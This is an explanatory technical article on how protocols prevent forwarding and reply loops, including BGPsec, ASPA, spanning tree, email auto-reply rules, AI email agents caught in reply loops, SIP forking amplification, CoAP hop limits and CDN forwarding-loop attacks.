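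In the example, network 10 signs an announcement addressed to 20. Network 20 adds a signature that covers 10's signature and names 30 as the recipient, and 30 does the same for 40. If 40 deletes 20 and its signature, verification fails because 10's signature names 20 as the recipient but the next signature comes from 30. Network 40 also can't insert another network's number without that network's private key. Network 20 still has to look for its own number in the record to detect a loop, and signatures don't protect an operator who has switched that check off.

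The signatures reach the end of the path only if every network along it supports BGPsec. Routers without BGPsec ignore the optional part of the announcement that carries the signatures and do not pass it on. Networks that adopt BGPsec early therefore gain little unless their neighbours adopt it too.

In May 2025, nearly eight years after the standard appeared, no network used BGPsec in production. According to APNIC's article, no known hardware router supported it either. The researchers tested five software routers, all modified versions of older programs. One, FRR, accepted signatures made with any key in the directory, even one that belonged to a different network. It also crashed when another of the five sent it a signed route. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) still described adoption as limited and attributed this to complexity.

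A simpler scheme, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), is spreading faster. A network publishes a signed list of its providers, the networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Other networks check the paths they receive against these lists, without any change to BGP announcements. A normal path climbs from customers to providers, crosses at most one link between equals, and then descends to customers. If a path descends and then climbs again, a customer has probably passed one provider's route on to another provider by mistake.

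In an example from APNIC (2026), network 1 lists only network 5 as its provider. Network 2 gets a route from network 1 and wrongly announces it to network 3, one of network 2's providers. A route that network 3 receives from a customer should have passed from customer to provider at every step, so network 2 would have to be a provider of network 1. Because network 2 is not on network 1's list, network 3 can reject the route.

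ASPA tests whether a path is plausible, while BGPsec tests whether the route announcement travelled that path. A path can pass either test and fail the other, so Azimov and colleagues call the two complementary. Under ASPA, a provider may still be able to send forged paths to its own customers. Azimov and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the customer has a contract with the provider and can leave.

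APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 87 networks with published provider lists at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) counted 4,136 on 16 November 2026, or roughly one network in twenty. Of the 15 networks that appear most often on other networks' lists, nine still publish no list of their own, including Hurricane Electric, which 621 networks name as a provider. A list also has no effect until somebody checks paths against it. In July 2026, APNIC described the level of checking on the public internet as low, and the rules for checking were still a draft.

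### Ethernet and spanning tree

Ethernet, the usual technology for wired networks inside buildings, has no hop limit or path record. Its messages, called frames, travel through switches. When a switch receives a broadcast frame, which is meant for every machine, it sends copies out of every port except the one the frame arrived on. If the cables form a loop, the frame comes back and the switch sends it around again.

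When a network has more than one loop, copies of a broadcast frame multiply. Suppose four switches each have a cable to the other three. A switch that receives a broadcast frame from one of the others forwards it to the remaining two, so the multiplication factor is 2. A frame from a computer on one switch starts as three copies, and after twenty hops there are more than 1.5 million. The copies keep multiplying because nothing in a frame limits how many hops it can travel.

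Administrators still want spare cables in case one fails. The spanning tree protocol lets them keep spares by blocking links until no loop remains. The switches choose one switch as the root, and control messages spread outwards from it. Each switch uses these messages to work out its shortest path to the root, and the switches block the links that aren't on any of these paths. In the example, three of the six cables stay open and the other three are in reserve. If an open cable fails, the switches recalculate and open a blocked one.

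A switch keeps a port blocked for as long as suitable control messages keep arriving there. When they stop, it treats another link as failed and opens the port. But the messages may also stop because a switch is too busy to send or process them, or because a cable carries traffic in only one direction. Opening the port then creates a loop. A hop counter or path record stops a message that carries bad information, but spanning tree needs correct messages to keep arriving.

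The Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston lost its network in November 2002 after spanning tree failed. Kilbridge (2003), in *Computer Crash*, reports that a researcher inadvertently flooded the network with data on 13 November. Kilbridge blames a traffic-directing program that could not cope with the volume of data and the complexity of the network. *All Systems Down*, an account from *CIO* magazine, identifies the fault as a spanning tree loop. Several gigabytes of data that the researcher had uploaded to a file-sharing application circulated in the loop and clogged the links. Other switches then used their computing power to recalculate their spanning trees instead of directing traffic. Staff turned off a switch at 1.45 p.m., which triggered more recalculation.

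The network had outgrown the protocol's default settings. John Halamka, the hospital's chief information officer, said afterwards that parts of it were ten hops from the root, while the defaults allowed for a network at most seven hops across.

The hospital's diagnostic tools were no help because they worked only from within the failed network. Cisco, which had supplied the equipment, flew in experts and hardware, and the network partly recovered before slowing down again. After 24 hours the hospital shut it down and switched to paper. The outage lasted four days, and everyone from ward clerks to the chief executive carried records and test results by hand. Many interns had never written an order on paper. The emergency room stayed open, and admissions continued at their usual rate.

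In a message to a standards mailing list, *News Article "Beth Israel Deaconess copes with a massive computer crash"*, shyam wrote that engineers were already preparing a change to the spanning tree standard that addressed this and similar problems. Under this change, a switch would keep a port blocked if the control messages arriving there kept showing a worse path to the root than its own. Such messages suggest that the switch at the other end is not receiving the better information, so opening the port could create a loop.

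## Email: forwarding limits and rules for automatic replies

Email can have both forwarding loops and reply loops. Servers detect forwarding loops using a hop count and a path record that build up in the message's header, the block of labelled lines above the text. Each reply starts with a new header, so preventing reply loops requires rules about when a program may answer.

### Counting the Received lines

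Every mail server that handles a message adds a header line that begins with "Received:" and gives the server's name and the time. A server can detect a loop by counting these lines and refusing a message that has too many. In *SMTP*, the standard for passing mail between servers, Klensin (2008) calls this method "effective, although rarely optimal" and recommends a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines. Servers may use another method, but they must have some way to stop simple loops. IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft of the next version, keeps this threshold.

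Unlike a packet's hop limit, the count of Received lines starts at zero and rises, and each receiving server sets its own maximum. A sender therefore can't make a message circulate longer by choosing a higher starting value, and the server with the lowest maximum ends the loop.

Thresholds once varied widely. *Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997) reports that some legitimate messages took as many as 20 hops. Bernstein notes elsewhere that the common mail server sendmail typically set its limit only slightly above that, refusing messages with more than 25 Received lines. Bernstein's own server, qmail, allowed 100. A high threshold is safer for ordinary mail, but each loop generates more traffic before it is stopped. A 25-megabyte message that circulates until it has 100 Received lines generates about 2.5 gigabytes of traffic.

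A misconfigured mail server can disrupt this count more than a misconfigured router can disrupt a hop limit, because deleting the earlier Received lines resets the count for every server. If one server in a loop of three does this, the message never has more than three lines and can circulate forever. Cisco, whose mail-filtering appliance stops a message at 100 lines, names removing these lines as a common cause of runaway loops. Administrators may want to remove them because, as Klensin warns, the lines can reveal the names of machines inside an organisation's network.

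### Forwarding to several addresses

Until a message reaches the mailbox it is addressed to, servers have a better way to prevent loops than counting hops. A domain's owner publishes a list of the domain's mail servers, each with a preference number. A server running qmail passes a message only to a server closer to the destination than itself. Among the listed servers, a lower number means closer. Each hop brings the message closer to its destination, so it can't return to a server it has already passed through.

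Forwarding cancels this safeguard because it gives the message a new destination, and the distance starts again. Bernstein describes a user with accounts on three servers who wants every message to arrive in all three, so he sets each account to forward to the other two. Each copy that arrives produces two more. With a limit of 50 hops, the original sender would receive 2^50 failure notices, more than a quadrillion.

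Qmail prevents this by recording each message's path. When it forwards a message for an address, it adds a "Delivered-To:" line containing that address, and it refuses any message that already has exactly that line. In the example, account 1 forwards to accounts 2 and 3, which forward to each other and back to 1. Every copy stops when it reaches an account it has already visited, and the sender gets six failure notices. If only two of the three servers keep this record, the sender still gets only a few notices. If only one does, the other two pass the message back and forth until a hop count stops them, and the sender gets a few hundred notices.

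Bernstein introduced the Delivered-To header field for qmail. An IETF draft later gave it a common definition and listed loop detection among its uses.

### The empty return address

Every email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the one in the From line. Servers report delivery failures to the other, called the return address. It is part of the envelope, the delivery instructions that servers exchange separately from the message, and the last server copies it into a "Return-Path:" line.

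A server that accepts a message and then can't deliver it must send a failure notice, or bounce, to the return address. That notice may be undeliverable too. Suppose a misconfigured program sends a message to a closed mailbox and gives a return address that doesn't exist. The first server's notice fails, and the next server would have to send a notice about the notice. Two rules in the IETF's draft stop the chain after one notice. A server must leave the return address of a failure notice empty, and it must not send a notice about a message whose return address is empty.

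ICMP similarly bans error messages about error messages, but an empty return address also works on programs written by programmers who have never heard of the rule, because the programs have nowhere to send a reply. This protection fails if software replaces the empty address. Bernstein found mail programs that turned it into an address containing a server's name, so qmail discards any mail sent to an address in that form. The protection also fails if a program replies to the address in the From line instead of the return address.

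Under this rule alone, nobody would learn that a failure notice was lost. Lost notices usually result from a correctable error in the return address, so qmail reports them to the local administrator. The report has its own special return address, and if the report fails, qmail sends nothing further. A message can lead to a failure notice, and a failure notice to a report, but never the reverse, so the sequence has to end.

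### The rules of RFC 3834

The rules for failure notices don't cover vacation responders, because these programs reply to messages that have arrived safely. Moore's standard, RFC 3834, does cover them. It uses MUST for absolute requirements and SHOULD for rules that a programmer may depart from for a good reason.

| Rule for the responder | Strength |
|---|---|
| Do not blindly answer every message | MUST |
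| Do not answer mail whose Auto-Submitted field has any value except "no" | SHOULD |
| Do not repeat an absence notice to the same sender for several days, by default seven | SHOULD |
| Send an absence notice only if the message lists the recipient's own address, for example under To or Cc | SHOULD |
| Never answer an empty return address | MUST |
| Send the answer to the return address, not to the From or Reply-To address | SHOULD |
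| Send each answer to one recipient only | SHOULD |
| Label each answer "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" | SHOULD |

The Auto-Submitted field has three standard values. Programs use "auto-replied" for direct answers and "auto-generated" for mail they send on their own, such as a nightly report. The value "no" means a person wrote the message, but people's mail normally leaves the field out, so a responder treats a message without it as written by a person.

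The rule about listed addresses helps keep absence responders from answering mailing list posts. If ten subscribers have responders, a post to the list reaches all ten, but it is addressed to the list and not to them, so none of the ten should answer. The rule also stops a responder from answering when its owner received a blind copy. Moore accepts this because people rarely use blind copies.

Moore directs automatic replies to the return address because people use the other address fields for their own purposes. For example, someone may set Reply-To to a whole mailing list so that colleagues can discuss the answers. A person can judge whether to reply to the whole list, but an absence responder would send its notice to everyone on it.

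The marker works only if responders label their own answers and ignore labelled mail, but both rules are only SHOULDs. The ban on answering mail with an empty return address is a MUST, but it stops responders from answering an automatic reply only if that reply was sent with an empty return address, which Moore permits but does not require.

### Two absence responders

Ann and Ben are both away, and Ann sent Ben a message just before she left. In the table, a responder that obeys follows all of Moore's rules. One that doesn't obey answers every message, sends its replies to the From address, doesn't label them as automatic, and keeps no record of whom it has answered.

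| Message | Neither obeys | Only Ben's obeys | Only Ann's obeys | Both obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann's message | Ann's message | Ann's message | Ann's message |
| 2 | Ben's notice | Ben's notice, labelled | Ben's notice | Ben's notice, labelled |
| 3 | Ann's notice | Ann's notice | Ann's notice, labelled | None |
| 4 | Ben's notice | None | Ben's notice | |
| 5 | Ann's notice | | None | |
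| Total | No end | 3 | 4 | 2 |

When both responders follow the rules, the label stops the exchange at once. When only one does, the label has no effect, and the seven-day rule ends the exchange instead. If only Ben's responder follows the rules, it stops after one notice, as Exchange does. If only Ann's does, it answers Ben's first notice, because that notice has no label to show that it came from a machine. It doesn't answer the next one, because it has already written to Ben within the week.

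The exchange does not restart after the seven days, because each responder sends a reply only when a message arrives. But a system that sends each message from a new address, such as a help desk that gives every case its own address, would get a notice every time.

### Forged senders

If neither responder obeys the rules, an attacker can start such an exchange by sending Ben a single message with Ann's address forged as the sender, just as a forged packet can start one between two DNS servers. If both obey, Ann receives one automatic reply to a message she never wrote.

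Moore warns in the security section that email addresses are easy to forge and that attacks remain possible against any responder that answers without first authenticating the sender. The rules limit the damage but "cannot entirely prevent attacks". Several of them are meant to leave an attacker little to exploit. They keep the response short, send it to one recipient, and exclude attachments and long quotations from the original.

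An attacker can still send a victim many small answers by writing to many responders in the victim's name. Templeton, in *Autresponse Standards*, adds that a message with several recipients should produce only one automatic answer, since otherwise each delivery could trigger another. Some mail operators reacted to misdirected answers by blocking all mail from sites that ran responders. Templeton considers this too broad and suggests that operators who insist on blocking should block only the automatic answers, which they can easily identify by the Auto-Submitted label.

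The label isn't protected against forgery either. A sender can leave it off an automatic message, or add it to an ordinary one, which prevents an automatic reply. Moore asks that mail programs let people set it by hand, because this is useful for testing.

### How well the label works in practice

Martin Tournoij, a programmer, wrote a detector for automatic mail in 2015 and ran it on about 100,000 messages from a personal archive and a company archive. The detector had to check many signs besides Auto-Submitted. Tournoij added a Microsoft field for requesting that no automatic replies be sent, three fields that identify mailing lists and newsletters, and Precedence, an older field with no firm definition.

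Some automatic mail had none of these. For those messages, the detector checks whether the sender's address begins with "noreply", whether the message has a formatted version but no plain text, and whether it contains traces of the software that produced it. One such trace, from a programming library called JavaMail, appeared on thousands of newsletters and order confirmations but on only about five ordinary messages in 50,000. Tournoij says the detector has worked well for years but doesn't give a count of the messages it missed.

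As a last precaution, Tournoij's system sends at most one automatic reply to each address every five minutes. It drops extra replies instead of delaying them. If the other side answers within seconds, the system drops its next reply and the loop ends, because neither side has anything left to answer. But if the other side always takes six minutes, every reply gets through and the loop continues at about ten rounds an hour.

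Systems without such a precaution still get caught in loops between two automatic responders. In *Mechanism to disconnect/stop infinite auto reply loops*, Pavlecic (2023) asked the makers of a customer-service product for help after automatic replies had looped with a customer's responder. The most recent loop had produced around 10,000 messages. It stopped only when staff removed the automatic reply, and they then had to close thousands of emails by hand.

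The label can also disappear between the mailbox and the program that needs it. Nylas, a company that gives programs access to people's mailboxes, leaves header fields out of its results unless the programmer asks for them. Even then, the original labels may be missing for two of the connection types it supports, because Nylas returns only the header fields it generates itself. Some older mail systems never label absence notices. Nylas suggests searching the subject line for phrases such as "out of office" in these cases, but warns that this can catch messages from people writing about their holidays.

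Filtering on the label too strictly can block legitimate mail. Atlassian's help-desk software, Jira Service Management, filters out incoming mail with an Auto-Submitted value such as "auto-generated" or "auto-replied". Atlassian's *Emails sent by customers are "Rejected" by Jira Service Management mail handler* lists this as one reason customers' requests fail to arrive. Moore asks responders not to answer labelled mail, which is milder than refusing it. A customer's monitoring system may have good reason to send an automatic fault report, and the help desk could open a case for it without replying.

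### ARMM and the IRC notice

Programs on other networks had the same trouble before email had a standard label. Dick Depew wrote a program called ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) to cancel posts from anonymous-posting sites on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups. It cancelled a post by publishing a control message. According to *ARMM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the program mistook its own control messages for anonymous posts. On the night of 30 March 1993, it kept responding to its control messages with new ones and posted more than 200 messages to news.admin.policy, a group about running Usenet.

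Each message added text to the previous message's identifier, subject and other header lines, until single header lines filled several screens. A search for duplicates would have missed this loop because every message had a different identifier. A limit on subject length would have caught it, because the subject grew with every message and its length was therefore an accidental count of them. The simplest remedy would have been for the program to ignore its own posts. Moore's rules came eleven years later and explicitly exclude Usenet and instant messaging.

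The ban on automatic replies to a NOTICE in Internet Relay Chat (IRC) dates from the same year as ARMM's failure. It is stricter than Moore's SHOULD and also covers servers, which may not even return an error message. The NOTICE label is harder to lose than an optional header field, because every chat message must have a type. But the sender still chooses the type, and a program that sends its replies as ordinary messages looks like a person. Some newer chat platforms label the bot's account instead. IRC's rule also has no equivalent of the seven-day memory. If one bot replies with notices and another wrongly answers them with ordinary messages, the first bot may answer each one, and the exchange can continue indefinitely.

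### AI agents that answer email

An AI agent that handles its owner's mail fits Moore's definition of a personal responder, which includes any program that classifies a message's contents and answers accordingly. But the seven-day rule applies only to notices that someone can't read or answer mail, and an agent that answers questions may have to write to the same person several times a day. It therefore can't use that rule, which ended the exchange when only one of the two responders was well behaved, so it depends much more on the label.

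*Auto-reply detection* (Algor and Belyea, 2026) reports that AI customer service agents sold by Ada got into email loops, some thousands of turns long, with customers' automatic replies. The loops were hard to detect and significantly raised the cost of running the model. Ada was already checking headers for absence notices, but this missed notices without a recognisable field. The customers' responders presumably had no seven-day memory, which would have stopped them after one notice.

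Ada's engineers considered using a separate program to classify every message before it reached the agent. This check would always run, but it would assess each message in isolation. Instead, they relied on the agent's own model to recognise automatic mail and use a tool to end the conversation. The model can use the whole exchange to detect when it isn't making progress, and this method needs no extra model call. However, nothing guarantees that the model will use the tool.

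The tool now detects about 8,000 automatic messages a week and has a category for other companies' AI agents. Algor and Belyea found no false positives when they tested it on stored conversations. They don't say how many automatic messages the tool misses, and those are the ones that can cause loops.

Other companies' documentation focuses more on recognising the label than on setting it. Cloudflare's *Email agent*, a guide to building agents on that company's network, includes a function that checks incoming mail for Auto-Submitted and two similar fields. Developers have to call this function, and the guide's opening example doesn't, so its agent answers every message it receives. Cloudflare automatically adds the agent's name and identifier to messages sent with its standard function. According to Cloudflare's *Email headers*, Auto-Submitted isn't among the fields the company adds, but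 developers may set it.

Two agents built this way could both check for automatic mail and still fail to recognise each other. Each agent's messages would have the Auto-Submitted label only if its developer had thought to add it. The messages might also have a field naming the agent, which would identify the sender as a machine, but the function doesn't look for that field.

Hermes, an agent program that people run on their own machines, checks for automatic mail by default. Nous Research's *Email Setup* states that Hermes ignores mail with an Auto-Submitted field, bulk mail, and mail from addresses such as noreply. The guide describes the fields that keep Hermes's replies in the right conversation, but it doesn't mention one that labels them as automatic. Hermes also ignores all senders its owner hasn't approved, which is a more effective barrier. An owner can also have it send each stranger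 one polite refusal and then nothing for 24 hours, a shorter version of Moore's seven-day rule.

AgentMail's *Email for AI Agents* describes a service that provides mailboxes for agents. Developers can set Auto-Submitted by adding it to a message's header fields, but the commands for sending and replying have no separate option for it. To keep an agent from answering the same message twice, AgentMail recommends marking each message as "replied" once the agent has dealt with it. This prevents duplicate replies but not reply loops, because every message in a loop is new.

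### A count that replies inherit

Cloudflare has another safeguard that works without a label. It blocks replies to any message with more than 100 entries in its References field, which lists the identifiers of earlier messages in the conversation. Mail software normally copies this list into a reply and adds the identifier of the message being answered, so the list's length shows how many replies deep the conversation is. Cloudflare (2025) used this when it began letting programs on its network carry on email conversations, giving the example of an AI model answering mail. Cloudflare's *Limits* describes the block as a way to reduce reply loops.

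Suppose someone else's responder writes first and each reply adds one entry. The agent answers messages with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100 entries, and Cloudflare blocks its answer to the message with 102. By then the agent has still sent 51 pointless replies, though that is far fewer than the thousands of turns at Ada.

The limit works only if the other side preserves the list. According to *Sending Replies and Forwards*, EmailEngine, a program that connects other software to mailboxes, shortens any list of more than 21 entries to the first identifier and the 20 most recent. If one of Cloudflare's agents were in a loop with an agent that used EmailEngine, the incoming messages would never have more than 21 entries, so the limit of 100 would never apply. A responder that omits the list restarts the count with every message. Moore says only that responders SHOULD include it, and Tournoij remarks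 that a surprising number of responders omit even the field that identifies the message they are answering.

Cloudflare also allows an agent only one reply to each incoming message, and only to the address it came from. This limits the fan-out to one, so an exchange between two such agents can be long but can't branch into several.

### Agents that are supposed to write to each other

Some developers want their agents to exchange mail. Nylas explains how to give two agents, one for research and one for reports, their own mailboxes so that they can write to each other. If both agents labelled their mail and ignored labelled mail, as Moore recommends, they couldn't work together. Their developer has to stop the labelling, the ignoring, or both, and then the label no longer protects the agents from loops.

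Moore did foresee programs that invite answers from other programs. The standard requires such programs to prevent loops (a MUST) but doesn't specify a method. Nylas advises developers to have an agent ignore its own messages, because the service notifies it of outgoing as well as incoming mail, and an agent that doesn't check the sender will answer itself, as ARMM did. Nylas also recommends a maximum number of turns per conversation and, in case a programming error causes a "reply storm", a limit on how fast an agent may send replies. Each developer has to build these limits into the agent, and a correspondent can't tell from an incoming email whether the other side has any.

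## Proxies for calls and web pages: when a hop counter was not enough

A proxy is a server that passes a request from one machine towards another and returns the answer along the same route. Internet calls, web pages and messages between small devices often pass through several proxies in a row. If one proxy's settings point back to an earlier one, the request enters a forwarding loop, like a packet caught between two routers. But a proxy can send one request to several places at once, and it can rewrite or delete any line of a request, including the one meant to stop loops. Many proxies also let customers decide where requests go.

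### Max-Forwards and forking

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls over the internet. When Ann calls Ben, her phone sends a request called an INVITE, which proxies pass along until it reaches Ben's phone. *SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002) gives requests a hop limit called Max-Forwards. A proxy that receives a request with a zero in this field must not forward it, and normally returns the error "Too many hops". Otherwise, the proxy subtracts one and forwards the request. If the field is missing, the proxy adds it, normally with a value of 70.

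Operators can't safely choose a much lower value. Lower values can cause trouble for calls that continue into the ordinary telephone network, where the Max-Forwards field can determine the value of a separate hop counter. Partly for this reason, Mierla (2014), in *maxfwd*, set the default maximum in one SIP server program to 70.

Rosenberg's 2002 standard also lets a proxy fork a request, which means sending it to several destinations. If Ben has registered a desk phone and a mobile, both can ring at once. A hop limit such as Max-Forwards doesn't restrict this fan-out. The standard let each proxy decide whether to check for loops.

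### One call and 2^71 requests

*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker opens two accounts, *a* and *b*, on each of two proxies, P1 and P2. Each account lists both accounts on the other proxy as places to reach its owner.

A call to *a* on P1 becomes two requests to P2. These become four requests to P1, then eight to P2, and so on. Max-Forwards stops the doubling after 70 rounds and a total of 2^71 − 1 requests, or about 2.4 × 10^21. The proxies must also store each request until it gets an answer, so near the end they would have at least 2^70 open at once.

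The attacker can even do this with one account on one server. The account lists its own address twice, with a different meaningless parameter at the end of each. The server treats these as two destinations, but it removes the parameters when it looks the address up, so both requests come back to the same account. The attacker can also add an uninvolved victim's address to every account, so that each fork sends the victim another request.

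Engineers tried the attack at a SIP testing event, using more than two proxies that all capped Max-Forwards at 20. After a handful of setup messages, the proxies began flooding each other with traffic. The engineers let it run for several hours and estimated that it would have finished in just under ten days. With a limit of 70, it would have taken trillions of years. A few proxies restarted during the test and rejoined the attack because they had saved the accounts' forwarding instructions. Sparks and colleagues concluded that stopping such an attack on the public internet might require all the affected operators to act together.

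A lower cap on Max-Forwards was considered, but it would have limited how far ordinary calls could travel, possibly so much that existing networks would fail. Relying on lawsuits against attackers was also rejected, because some services open an account for anyone with an email address, the overload could destroy the records that show who set up the attack, and somebody might cause the overload by accident.

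### Recognising a request already seen

The first repair uses a path record, a list called Via to which each SIP proxy adds its own name. A proxy can't reject every request that already lists its name, the way a BGP router can reject any route that contains its own network's number, because some requests legitimately pass through the same proxy twice. For example, a proxy might redirect a call for Ben's work address to his private address, and the call might then return to the same proxy under the new address. SIP engineers call this a spiral.

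To tell a loop from a spiral, the proxy adds a fingerprint to its Via line, a short number calculated from the request's target address and any other fields the proxy uses to choose the next destination. When a request arrives with the proxy's name already in the list, the proxy calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches the old one, nothing that affects the route has changed, so the proxy rejects the request as a loop. Otherwise, it forwards the request.

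Sparks and colleagues require every proxy that forks a request to make sure the request isn't looping. A proxy that forwards to only one destination may skip the check, since Max-Forwards is enough there. If both proxies in the four-account attack check for loops, the call sets off only 14 further requests:

| Round | Requests sent | Rejected as loops | Forwarded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to P2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
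| 2, to P1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, to P1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In round 2, for example, P1 rejects the two requests for *a*, where the call started, and forwards the two for *b*, which they have not yet visited. By round 4, every request is for an account it has already visited.

The check takes little computation. Each proxy must read the Via lines added before it, so a request that passes through *n* proxies requires at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 inspections, or 2,485 for 70 proxies.

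An attacker with more accounts can still cause a great deal of traffic. If each of ten accounts forwards to all ten, a request can visit the other nine in 362,880 different orders before it has to return to an account it has already visited. No proxy can detect a loop until that happens. Ten accounts produce 9,864,100 requests in total, while five produce only 325, because each additional account adds many more requests than the one before it.

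### A breadth limit shared among branches

The second repair limits how many branches of a request may be active at the same time. Each request carries a number called Max-Breadth, normally 60, and a proxy that forks the request must divide this number among the copies. A request that starts with 4 might split into two requests with 2 each, and then into four with 1 each. A proxy that receives a 1 can still try several destinations one after another, or it can return an error to avoid the wait.

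Each proxy lowers Max-Forwards and gives every branch the full remaining value. It changes Max-Breadth only when it forks a request, by dividing the value among the branches. If branches used up their share of the breadth permanently, the two fields together would limit the total number of requests. A Max-Breadth of 60 and a Max-Forwards of 70 would allow at most 60 requests in each of 70 rounds, or 4,200 in all.

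Sparks and colleagues rejected this version because it would have greatly changed how many destinations a call could reach and would probably have broken existing networks. Instead, a proxy can reuse a branch's share once that branch has finished. If a request arrives with a breadth of 4 and the proxy has eight destinations to try, it sends four copies and tries the fifth destination when one of them fails.

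As a result, Max-Breadth limits how many requests are active at once, but not the total. The attack with ten accounts still produces almost ten million requests, but more slowly, which gives operators time to notice it and disable the accounts. An attacker can also start several calls, each with a new allowance of 60. Anyone who divides an allowance among AI agents must also decide whether an agent that finishes should return its share.

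### Devices that start a new request

Some equipment in telephone networks acts as a back-to-back user agent rather than a proxy. It answers the incoming request as if it were the phone being called, then sends a new request as if it were the caller. This lets it hide each side's details from the other. Because the outgoing request is technically new, the device could set Max-Forwards back to 70 and leave out the Via list without breaking the 2002 standard.

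Sparks and colleagues warned in 2008 that if a loop contained two such devices, neither might be able to detect it. Kaplan and Pascual (2014), in *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)*, report that endless loops had already occurred "numerous times" in working networks and caused outages. Misconfiguration usually created the loops, but they became endless because they passed through devices that reset the counter.

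Some manufacturers had tried to detect these loops by counting the open calls between the same two addresses, or by putting an identifier in a field that they hoped other equipment would leave alone. Ordinary calls also fork and spiral, so it is hard to decide how many repeats indicate a loop, and another back-to-back device in the loop can interfere with the identifier.

Kaplan and Pascual require these devices to copy Max-Forwards from the incoming request to the new one and subtract one. They must also pass on Max-Breadth. Automatic replies normally don't inherit a counter from the message that triggered them. Manufacturers must make this copying the default, but they may let operators turn it off. Some operators want to, because the counter reveals how many hops a request has already made. Kaplan and Pascual let each administrator choose between hiding this number and detecting loops.

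### Hop-Limit in CoAP

The Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP) is a web-like protocol for sensors and other small devices. *Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP) Hop-Limit Option* (Boucadair, 2020) added a hop limit to it, originally for a system that lets networks under attack send requests for help through chains of proxies. New CoAP proxies must support the option and enable it by default.

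The limit starts at 16 unless an operator chooses another value, up to 255. Boucadair considers 16 high enough for most loop-free networks and low enough to keep a loop from using up much of the proxies' capacity.

Suppose proxies A, B and C form a loop, and a sensor sends A a request without a Hop-Limit. If A's operator has configured it to add the option, as Boucadair recommends, A inserts a Hop-Limit of 16 and sends the request to B. B lowers it to 15, C to 14, and A to 13. After five laps, A sends B the request with a Hop-Limit of 1. B lowers it to zero and doesn't forward the request.

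B then returns a "Hop Limit Reached" error containing its own name. The error travels back along the route the request took, and each proxy puts its own name in front if there is room. A and then C add their names, so the error reaches B again with the list "C A B". Because B's own name is in the list, B must not forward the error and should alert its administrators, who now have the names of all the proxies in the loop. The proxies build this list only after a request has run out of hops, so ordinary requests don't have to carry it.

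A proxy that doesn't recognise the Hop-Limit should forward it unchanged, so one proxy that does is enough to end a loop. But Boucadair allows proxies at the edge of an organisation's network to delete or rewrite the number, because an outside sender may have set it too low for the request to get across. If a loop crosses that edge on every lap, the count can start again each time, and Boucadair only advises caution about this. The edge proxies may also remove the names from error reports to hide the network's layout, which makes the loop harder to locate.

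The count can also be lost between protocols. When a gateway turns a CoAP request into a web request, it replaces the Hop-Limit with a path record, and a gateway translating in the other direction inserts a new Hop-Limit. Proxies can still detect loops within each protocol, but they may miss a loop that repeatedly passes through both gateways.

### Loops through content delivery networks

A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of its customers' web pages on servers around the world. When a reader asks for a page that the nearest server doesn't have, the server forwards the request to the customer's own website. The customer chooses this forwarding address, so a malicious customer can enter the address of another CDN server.

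Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks*, opened customer accounts with 16 providers and found all of them vulnerable to some form of loop. Eleven of the providers required only an email address to open an account.

Nine providers could recognise their own requests when they came back, so an attacker couldn't build a loop inside their networks. Akamai and Tencent counted hops, and apparently Akamai stopped at 12 and Tencent at 6. Alibaba, CloudFront and Level3 looked for their own entries in the Via header, which web requests also have. The other four used custom header fields or lists of server addresses.

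The researchers tested a loop inside MaxCDN, which had no such check. To avoid doing damage, they routed the loop through their own server, which delayed each request by 0.6 seconds. One request passed through that server 59 times in a minute.

Loops without a delay are much faster. In a laboratory test, a server that forwarded requests to itself handled the same request 511 times in about a tenth of a second. Each pass added an address to a header line, and the loop stopped when the line exceeded the server's size limit. The line's length acted as an accidental counter, as the length of the subject line could have done for ARMM. When the researchers removed the size limit, the request went round 28,231 times in five seconds and stopped only when the machine ran out of free connections.

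### Providers that removed each other's headers

To attack the nine providers with loop detection, a customer can build a loop across several networks. The first provider marks the request and forwards it to the second, which forwards it to the third, which sends it back to the first. The first provider should then recognise its own mark, unless one of the others has removed it. Chen and colleagues found several that did, or that let customers do it:

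| Provider in 2016 | What happened to the headers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MaxCDN | Customers could delete any header | A customer could disable every other provider's check |
| CDN77, CDNlion, CDN.net, CDNsun | The provider reset Via | Alibaba, CloudFront and Level3 no longer recognised their requests |
| KeyCDN | The provider reset the list of forwarding addresses | The list no longer grew until a server refused it |
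| Fastly | Customers could delete headers, except Fastly's own | Fastly's own check still worked |

The researchers then built a loop through Cloudflare, CDN77, MaxCDN and their own server, again with a delay of 0.6 seconds. They configured MaxCDN to delete every header that could reveal the loop or make the request longer. A single request circulated for more than five hours and passed through their server 17,266 times. The loop seems to have ended because of connection trouble between Cloudflare and their server, not because a safeguard worked.

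Timeouts did not end this loop. A server that has waited too long for an answer closes its connection to the next server. If each server in turn then abandons the request, the closures travel round the loop faster than the request and eventually catch up with it. But the closures stopped at CDN77, which continued with a request even after the previous server had closed the connection. CDN77 told the researchers that this behaviour was important for performance and that it was inclined to keep it.

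Retries can multiply the requests in a loop. CloudFront's servers repeat an unanswered request after 30 seconds and again after 60. A looping request never gets an answer, so each retry starts another loop. In one test, a single request had turned into 3,096 by the time the researchers shut down their end after 156 seconds.

An attacker can also let requests build up in loops and then redirect them all to a server that answers with a large file. Each answer goes back through every server as many times as the request did. In a test with three requests, the researchers turned about 3 megabytes of their traffic into 224 megabytes at a target server of their own.

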